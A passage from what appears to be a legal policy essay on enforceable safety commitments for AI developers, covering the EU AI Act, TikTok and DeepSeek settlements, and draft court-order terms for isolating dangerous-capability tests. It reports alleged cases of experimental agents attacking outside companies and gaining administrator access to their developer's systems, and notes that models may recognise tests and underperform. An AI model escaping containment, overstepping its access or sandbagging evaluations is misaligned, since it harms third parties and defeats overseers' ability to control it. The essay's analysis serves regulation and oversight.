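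4. During the dialogue, the developer of a systemic-risk model may offer commitments to reduce the risk.
5. The Commission may make those commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

If the dialogue fails, the Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has confirmed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. That threat gives the developer a strong reason to offer commitments. The developer also avoids a finding that it broke the law, since Article 93 lets the Commission accept commitments without one. Both sides therefore have much the same reasons to reach an agreement as the parties to an FTC settlement.

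The Commission can fine a developer without a court's permission, although the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. The maximum is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $60 billion, the maximum would be $1.8 billion, whereas the FTC could seek at most about $19 million for a year of daily violations.

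However, the Act does not clearly allow fines for breaking a commitment. Article 101 allows fines for a developer that violates the Act or fails to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but commitments are offered by the developer rather than requested by the Commission. Article 101 mentions them separately, as a factor in setting the size of a fine. The Commission would argue that breaking a binding decision violates the Act, and it would probably be right, because a binding commitment would be pointless if nobody could enforce it. But a developer facing a billion-dollar fine would dispute this, so the Commission would be wise to include in each decision a request for the same measures.

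Article 93 also does not specify how long commitments last, who checks them or when the Commission can reopen them. The parties would have to settle these terms in the decision.

It is also uncertain how far the procedure covers work inside a laboratory. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that "may stem from the development" of those models. Either provision could apply to a commitment about how OpenAI isolates experimental agents. A developer could avoid the question by offering the commitment voluntarily, but the Commission would have less leverage to ask for it.

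The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them, including Article 93 and fines, began a year later. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026, the enforcement powers had little or no track record. The Commission can hold a dialogue in private, so commitments may be under negotiation without the public knowing.

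### How TikTok gave up a rewards program

The Commission has used a similar power under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In spring 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission was concerned that the rewards program could be addictive, especially for children.

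The case is relevant to AI safety because it was about releasing a product without first assessing its risks. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on certain risks, including risks to mental health. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not done so, and on April 22, 2024, it opened formal proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the program while it investigated. TikTok itself suspended the program two days later.

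On August 5, the Commission made two commitments binding. TikTok had to withdraw the rewards program from the EU permanently and could not launch another program that would circumvent the withdrawal. The Commission closed the case after 105 days without deciding whether TikTok had broken the law. The commitments were the first it had accepted under the Digital Services Act.

The ban on circumvention works as a fencing-in term, though it isn't called one. Without it, TikTok could have relaunched the program under a new name or paid users in another currency. The ban also gives the Commission a way to address the problem in *Epic v. Apple*, where Apple defeated the injunction by charging a fee that the injunction did not mention.

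The sanctions are clearer than those under the AI Act. The Digital Services Act expressly lists breach of a binding commitment as a ground for a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue. The Commission can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily revenue until the company complies. It can reopen a case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the company gave it incomplete or misleading information.

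TikTok Lite was an easy case, though. The program was new, operated in only two EU countries, and could be abandoned without TikTok losing much. A frontier developer that had spent billions of dollars on a model would fight much harder. Even against TikTok, the Commission moved more slowly when more was at stake. A wider case it opened in February 2024 did not produce binding commitments until December 2025, and those covered only advertising transparency. The TikTok Lite case is therefore good evidence that a regulator can act fast when it can credibly threaten to suspend a product, but weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a demand to withdraw a major model.

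### What DeepSeek promised Italy

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, has accepted binding commitments from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of advanced AI models. It opened the case in June 2025, alleging that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly and immediately enough about hallucinations, which are false or invented statements that a model presents as fact.

DeepSeek offered to make its warnings more prominent and easier to understand. The authority made these commitments binding and announced in January 2026 that it had closed the case without finding a violation. DeepSeek must report to the authority on how it carries them out. If it breaks them, it faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and repeated breaches could lead to suspension of its business for up to 30 days. The authority can reopen the case on much the same grounds as the Commission could reopen TikTok's.

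The terms are modest. DeepSeek must warn users that its chatbot may be wrong, but it could fully meet that duty without making the model any more accurate. The FTC's order against Workado had the same limitation. A warning is a reasonable remedy for hallucinations because users who know about the problem can check the answers. It would not help a company like Hugging Face, which was attacked by agents it had never chosen to use.

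The case is more encouraging about which developers a regulator can bind. A frontier developer asked to accept a burdensome duty will object that its Chinese competitors will not be bound by it. Italy obtained commitments from one such competitor, DeepSeek, because the company offered its service to Italian consumers. A regulator in a large market could seek similar terms from American and Chinese developers on the same basis, at least for the products they sell there. It would have much less influence over models that a developer tests in its home country, or over weights that anyone can download.

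### Comparing the agreements

| Agreement | Trigger | Content | Checker | Sanction for breach | Power to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with California and Delaware, 2025 | OpenAI needed the states not to oppose its restructuring | Mission-only safety decisions, a committee that can halt releases, board and notice rules | The attorneys general, through notices, meetings and public reports | No set penalty in California's agreement; the state must sue | In California, both sides can end it in writing, without a judge |
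| Article 93 of the EU AI Act, since August 2026 | Commission dialogue with the developer of a systemic-risk model | Whatever risk-reduction measures the developer offers and the Commission accepts | The Commission, which can appoint experts to evaluate models | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, though the wording leaves room for dispute | Not specified in the article |
| TikTok Lite, 2024 | Suspected launch without a risk assessment | Permanent withdrawal of the rewards program and no circumvention | The Commission | Up to 6 percent of worldwide revenue, plus periodic penalties | The Commission can reopen on set grounds |
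| DeepSeek in Italy, 2026 | Allegedly inadequate warnings about hallucinations | Clearer warnings | The competition authority, starting from the company's own report | €10,000 to €10 million; possible suspension for repeated breaches | The authority can reopen on set grounds |

OpenAI's agreements have by far the most ambitious safety content and the weakest sanction. The two are probably connected, because a developer will promise a great deal about its mission and its committees if it faces no penalty for breaking its promises until a state has won a lawsuit. TikTok accepted a promise backed by enormous fines, but the promise was narrow and easy to keep. None of the completed agreements combines a demanding duty about how a developer tests or contains its models with an automatic penalty for breaking it.

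The OpenAI deal weakens one objection to consent orders, that no developer will agree to be bound alone. OpenAI accepted terms that none of its rivals had to, because it wanted consent to its restructuring that only the attorneys general could give. They lost most of their leverage once the restructuring was complete. California had made its consent conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI told it, but undoing the restructuring now would harm investors who had nothing to do with any breach, and a judge would be very reluctant to order it.

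The states may get another chance to seek stronger terms from OpenAI, which is considering a stock market listing as early as 2027. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the safety committee's rights will survive a listing. A listing does not automatically require notice to California, but it would if it reduced the nonprofit's rights as a shareholder or changed who controls the company. Investors dislike buying shares in a company that is fighting its home state over whether its research is a public nuisance, so OpenAI would have a strong reason to settle California's suit before it lists. In a settlement, California could ask for the inspection rights and penalties that it did not get in 2025.

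## Drafting an order around one safety commitment

If California and OpenAI settled, they would have to turn a promise about testing into terms that a judge could enforce. Suppose a developer has promised to run dangerous-capability tests only in isolated, monitored environments. These tests check whether a model can do something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network, and developers often run them without the safeguards built into the public version.

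### Three ways to write the promise

The **honesty draft** forbids false claims about the tests:

> *Illustration:* The developer must not misrepresent how it isolates or monitors any test of its AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

The **reasonableness draft** requires safeguards but leaves the details open:

> *Illustration:* The developer must keep reasonable safeguards to isolate and monitor every test of its AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

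Both have a model in the FTC's 2025 order against GoDaddy, a web-hosting company. In its complaint, the FTC alleged that GoDaddy advertised strong security while it was "blind to vulnerabilities and threats in its hosting environment", partly because it did not log security events. GoDaddy settled without admitting this. The order bans misrepresentations about security, according to the FTC's summary. It also requires a comprehensive security program, which GoDaddy must put in writing and show to its board at least once a year (FTC).

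The **controls draft** lists the safeguards and uses a test score to decide which systems need them:

> *Illustration:* The developer must not run a hacking test on a covered system unless the test machines have no connection to the internet or to other company systems, a separate computer records everything the system does, and the test stops automatically if the recording fails. A covered system is any AI system that completes at least half of the reference test without human help.

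The clause mentions other company systems because the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents also attacked the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. The reference test would be a fixed set of simulated break-ins described in an appendix to the order. The figure "at least half" is a placeholder.

### Seven changes that could defeat them

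| Change | Honesty draft | Reasonableness draft | Controls draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer renames a model | Works | Works | Works |
| It uses a model only inside the company | Partly: covers claims about tests, not everyday use | Partly: covers tests, not everyday use | Partly: covers hacking tests, not everyday use |
| It moves the work to an affiliate or contractor | Partly: covers only the developer's own claims | Partly: probably covers a contractor but not a sister company | Partly: probably covers a contractor but not a sister company |
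| It weakens its safety framework | Fails: it can withdraw the promise | Works | Works |
| The reference test no longer separates dangerous models from others | Works: needs no test | Works: needs no test | Fails: covers too many models or too few |
| A danger appears that the order does not list | Partly: only if the developer makes claims about it | Partly: experts may dispute whether it counts | Fails: covers only hacking |
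| Someone invents a safer method | Works | Works | Fails: forbids the new method |

A developer could not avoid any of the three drafts by renaming a model, because none of them names a product. All three also cover unreleased models, but only during testing. If an employee asked an unreleased agent to search the company's code for security flaws, the agent would use the same abilities as in a hacking test, but the drafts would not cover this use because the developer was not running a test.

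The order probably binds a contractor that tests the model on the developer's behalf, because the contractor acts as the developer's agent. A sister company that receives its own copy of the model and tests it for its own purposes is probably not bound. The honesty draft would therefore prohibit the developer from lying about either company's tests, but it would not prohibit the sister company from doing so.

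The honesty draft works only while the developer continues to make claims. Once the developer deletes the promise from its framework, it has nothing left to misrepresent. The other drafts put the duty in the order itself, so the duty remains even if the developer changes its framework.

New dangers cause the opposite problem. If models became able to design a new pathogen, the phrase "dangerous capabilities" in the honesty and reasonableness drafts could cover that, although the developer's experts might deny that a particular ability is dangerous. The controls draft would not apply. It would also block some improvements. For example, a future monitoring method might have an outside computer approve each of an agent's actions before the agent carries it out. That might be safer than complete isolation, but it would need a connection that the draft forbids.

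The reasonableness draft does best by this count, since it never fails outright. But it is adaptable because it specifies almost nothing, and in *LabMD* the Eleventh Circuit held an order with a similarly vague duty unenforceable. The controls draft fails most often, but its failures are easier to repair, and it is the only draft that would have given a judge something definite to check before the attack on Hugging Face.

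### Setting a capability threshold

The threshold is the hardest part to repair. The evaluator METR rates models by their time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 they had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization. An order that covered any model "as good as a skilled programmer" would therefore no longer distinguish the most dangerous models from ordinary ones.

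Tests quickly become too easy for new models. In January 2026, less than a year after publishing its first results, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. By METR's February progress report, the best models could already do almost all of the new collection. If that happened to the reference test, small and fairly harmless models would eventually pass the threshold too, and the developer would have a good case for relief. A model could also recognize the test, hold back, and score too low for the controls to apply. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

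METR has added tasks that depend on judgment, which are harder to score. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such results are informative, but an order should not depend on staff opinions that the developer could dispute. A simulated break-in is a better trigger because the agent either reaches the protected file or does not, but it would miss a model whose main danger lay in planning or persuasion.

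Even a checkable score can be imprecise. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's time horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model with a measured horizon of eight hours might have a true horizon of three and a half hours, or 18. At the current rate of progress, that error would shift the date when models cross a threshold by about four months in either direction. An order should therefore use the score on a fixed test as its trigger, not an estimate of how long the work would take a person.

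Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" shows how a dispute might go. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic meets the threshold when AI is plausibly doubling the pace of overall progress in capabilities, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded in early November that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR and relied on the public version of METR's investigation, but did not take part in it.

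The investigation did not settle the question for outsiders. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. All of them may have been acting in good faith, but if a safeguard had depended on the answer, Anthropic would have decided it, using a threshold it had revised earlier in the year.

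### What a 15-month delay would mean

Apple evaded its injunction for 15 months before the judge imposed a sanction. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons, the length of task that models can complete, are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double about 4.2 times while the government waited 15 months for a sanction. That is roughly 18-fold growth, from 27 hours to about 12 weeks of full-time work.

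The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent error would put the increase between about 14-fold and 25-fold. The larger uncertainty is whether the trend will continue. METR's original trend, for 2019 to 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months, which would give only a four- or fivefold increase.

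This calculation measures only capability. A task that is 18 times as long is not 18 times as dangerous, and a model that can work alone for weeks may be quite safe if the developer contains it well. The longer task is not 18 times as hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

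*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a broader criticism, comparing extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. The tasks that models were projected to complete 80 percent of the time were 33 times longer than in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than in Google's. This is good evidence that models do much worse on messy real work than on METR's tasks. It is less reassuring about containment, because breaking out of a test environment is closer to METR's checkable tasks. An agent can tell whether it has got out, and try again if it has not.

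Even with these corrections, 15 months is too long a delay for an order about models that developers replace within months.

### A stronger version

The strongest version would keep the safeguards in the controls draft and add seven terms:

> An order could include these terms:
>
> 1. **Coverage.** The safeguards apply to any machine-based system that the developer builds or controls, released or not, if it reaches the threshold on the current reference test. A system trained with more than a stated amount of computing is covered until the developer shows that it falls below the threshold. The safeguards apply whenever the developer runs a covered system without the protections of its public version, whether it calls the run a test, training or internal use.
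> 2. **Avoidance.** The developer must not rename, divide, transfer or contract out work to avoid the safeguards. It must not give a covered system to anyone who has not agreed in writing to follow them.
> 3. **Notice.** The developer must give the government and the assessor 14 days' notice before changing a safeguard, but it may strengthen one immediately.
> 4. **Equivalents.** The developer may replace a safeguard after the assessor confirms in writing that the replacement stopped at least as many escape attempts in the same trials.
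> 5. **Updates.** Every three months, three independent experts review the reference test and its threshold. If these no longer separate dangerous systems from others, the experts propose new ones to the judge.
> 6. **Rulings.** A technical referee decides any dispute about these terms within seven days. Either side may then ask the judge to decide it afresh.
> 7. **Halt.** If the government makes a sworn statement identifying the safeguard it believes has failed, the developer must stop the disputed kind of run until the referee rules. The halt ends after 10 days unless the judge extends it.

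An order can define its **coverage** by what a system does, as the FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid over facial recognition in its drugstores did. That order applies to "any machine-based system" that analyzes biometric information for security or surveillance, even if a person helps with the analysis (FTC). Similar coverage would mainly burden an AI developer's internal work. Engineers who wanted an unprotected model to search the company's code for flaws would have to copy the code to an isolated machine first. A judge might also refuse to extend the safeguards beyond tests if the government had proved only that the developer made false claims about its tests.

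The avoidance term would slow ordinary reorganizations and licensing deals, since lawyers would have to check each one. A breach would also be hard to prove, because the words "in order to" require evidence of motive. The government could instead ban any change that had the *effect* of avoiding the safeguards, but a judge might refuse that wording because a company could breach it through an ordinary business decision.

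Requiring the developer to notify the government before relaxing a safeguard would place little burden on either side, and courts are unlikely to object to it. The developer would have to wait two weeks before making the change, and the government would need someone who could understand the notice. OpenAI has already accepted a similar duty for certain corporate changes.

The equivalents term would cost more because the assessor would have to run the same attacks against the old and new safeguards. That comparison would give a judge a number to check, which the phrase "equally safe" would not. But a replacement could pass because the attacks were weak, so the assessor should use the most capable model available to generate them.

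Scheduled **updates** need to be frequent. At the current rate, task lengths could grow about tenfold between meetings if the experts met once a year, but less than twofold if they met every three months. The developer would have to pay for the experts and could not be sure for long which systems the order covered. Scheduled updates are also the term a court would be most likely to refuse after a trial, because an order has to state a company's duties itself. They would be safer in a settlement, especially since the experts can propose changes only to the test and the threshold, and the judge has to approve them.

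Quick rulings also work best in a settlement. If both sides agree, a federal judge can appoint a special master, an outsider who decides particular questions for the court. An FTC administrative order has no judge to make that appointment, which is a good reason to use a consent decree here. A special master who rules quickly will sometimes be wrong. But task lengths would grow by only about 5 percent in seven days, so a wrong ruling that a judge corrects a month later would do far less damage than a correct ruling that takes 15 months.

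The **halt** is the most burdensome term. Rite Aid's settlement is a partial precedent. According to the FTC's summary, it banned the company from using facial recognition for security for five years and requires it to stop using any such technology whose risks it cannot control. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the program required by the settlement must also include written assessments and testing of each system. The precedent is only partial because Rite Aid could run its stores without facial recognition, while a frontier developer cannot do without testing its models.

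A court would probably refuse a halt that began on the government's word alone and had no time limit, because a government normally has to persuade a judge before stopping a company's work. The sworn statement and the 10-day limit make the term easier to defend. The order should let the developer continue useful tests during the halt in another environment whose safeguards nobody disputes.

With these additions, the order would handle six of the seven changes fairly well. The exception is the appearance of a danger the order does not list. The experts could update the test for hacking, but they could not extend an order about escaped agents to cover pathogens. That extension would require the developer's agreement or a new case. Listing a broad enough set of dangers in the original order would reduce the problem, but only if the complaint supported it.

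### The best objections

The most technical objection is that an order would lock developers into poor methods. Nobody yet knows the best way to contain a highly capable agent. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed. Monitoring methods may be especially likely to become outdated. Boone reports OpenAI's own finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

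But the order only sets a minimum, and the developer can replace any part of it by proving that the substitute works. Recording what an agent does and stopping when the recording fails are also basic precautions, and a better method would probably add to them. The objection is still partly right, because a developer with a promising new safeguard would have to spend weeks proving that it worked, while its competitors could adopt it without that proof.

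Orders might also discourage candid promises. If a government can turn a published commitment into a 20-year duty, other developers' lawyers will advise them to publish less. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most of what those frameworks contain is still voluntary. Developers may also become less open with regulators. After OpenAI told the California attorney general's office how often it had lost control of agents, the number appeared in the state's complaint, and another developer might conclude that it is better off not counting such incidents.

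This objection is very strong against the honesty draft, because a developer can comply with that draft by saying nothing. It is weaker against the controls draft, whose duties apply whatever the developer says. Silence also offers little protection against a nuisance or unfairness claim, because neither claim requires a false statement. California's SB 53 prevents the largest developers from withdrawing their frameworks, but it does not prevent them from making the frameworks vaguer.

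An order could also reward candor by reducing the penalty for a failure that the developer reports within a day, and by stating that missing a voluntary goal is not a breach. These terms would help the developer under the order more than they would reassure its competitors, who would still see that a precise promise had made the government's case easier, so some loss of candor is likely. That loss is worth accepting for a promise about containment, because the public gains little from a candid promise that the developer can break without consequence. But a government should leave a developer's tentative estimates of risk out of an order, because they are useful mainly for their frankness.

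OpenAI's objection to being singled out concerns safety as well as fairness. If an order slowed a fairly careful developer, a less careful one could take the lead, and the public would be worse off.

The extra burden may be smaller than this suggests, because OpenAI and Anthropic say they already do much of what the order would require. OpenAI has said, according to Xinhua, that it is building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists isolated environments for training and evaluation among its protections. The order would add outside proof, notice and the possibility of a halt.

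The objection still has force against the halt. With three 10-day halts in a year, a developer would lose a month of some tests, while its competitors would lose no time. The order could limit the damage by exempting the training of new models under normal safeguards, and by ending its special terms once a statute imposed equivalent ones on every large developer. If the developer still could not keep up without running hacking tests in an environment that might leak, its competitors' conduct would be a reason to bring cases against them too, but not a good reason to leave other companies, such as Hugging Face, exposed to the tests.
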